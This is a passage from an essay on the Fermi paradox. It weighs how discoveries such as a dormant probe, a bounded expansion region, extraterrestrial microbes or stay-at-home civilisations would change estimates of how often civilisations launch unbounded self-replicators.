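If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model implies that no more than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations can become grabby if we are to expect even one other to have ever been active in our Galaxy. If astronomers found quiet neighbours, something would have to be preventing nearly all quiet civilisations from becoming grabby.

### What would shift the balance

A dormant probe in the solar system would be the most informative discovery within reach. *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2025) points out that an unusual shape or composition could make such a probe detectable long after it lost power. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) adds that finding one could imply that advanced life lasts long enough to travel across the Galaxy. Its relevance to containment would depend on whether it could copy itself.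 A probe like Voyager, which can't, would reveal little about restraint. An old replicator beside an intact asteroid belt would be direct evidence that a limit had held at least once, especially if its program contained a cap on copies.

A policed region might look like a group of stars wrapped in solar collectors, with a sharp edge where the expansion stopped. A frontier moving at a twentieth of the speed of light takes only 2,000 years to spread 100 light-years. We would be very unlikely to catch an unchecked outbreak while it was still that small, so the better explanation would be that something had stopped it. Police could have done so, but so could a shell of colonies that had chosen not to expand, or a fault in the machines.

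Finding abundant life without visible expansion would raise c, by an amount that depends on the kind of life. Peacock summarises Bostrom's argument for hoping that we find no life on Mars, not even extinct microbes. If life starts easily, whatever prevents visible expansion is more likely to come later, and may still lie ahead of us. Peacock concludes instead that finding complex life would be good news, because it would show that life can survive many dangers. If we found only microbes, we still wouldn't know how often life produces engineers. Astronomers haven't yet confirmed even microbes beyond Earth, and Vidal and colleagues call the claimed signs of life on the planet K2-18b highly speculative.

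Finding old technological civilisations that had stayed at home would be much better evidence. If astronomers found 100 of them and none had launched unbounded replicators, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 percent of such civilisations launch them. In a galaxy with 100,000 societies, Wiley's low figure, up to 3,000 could still do so.
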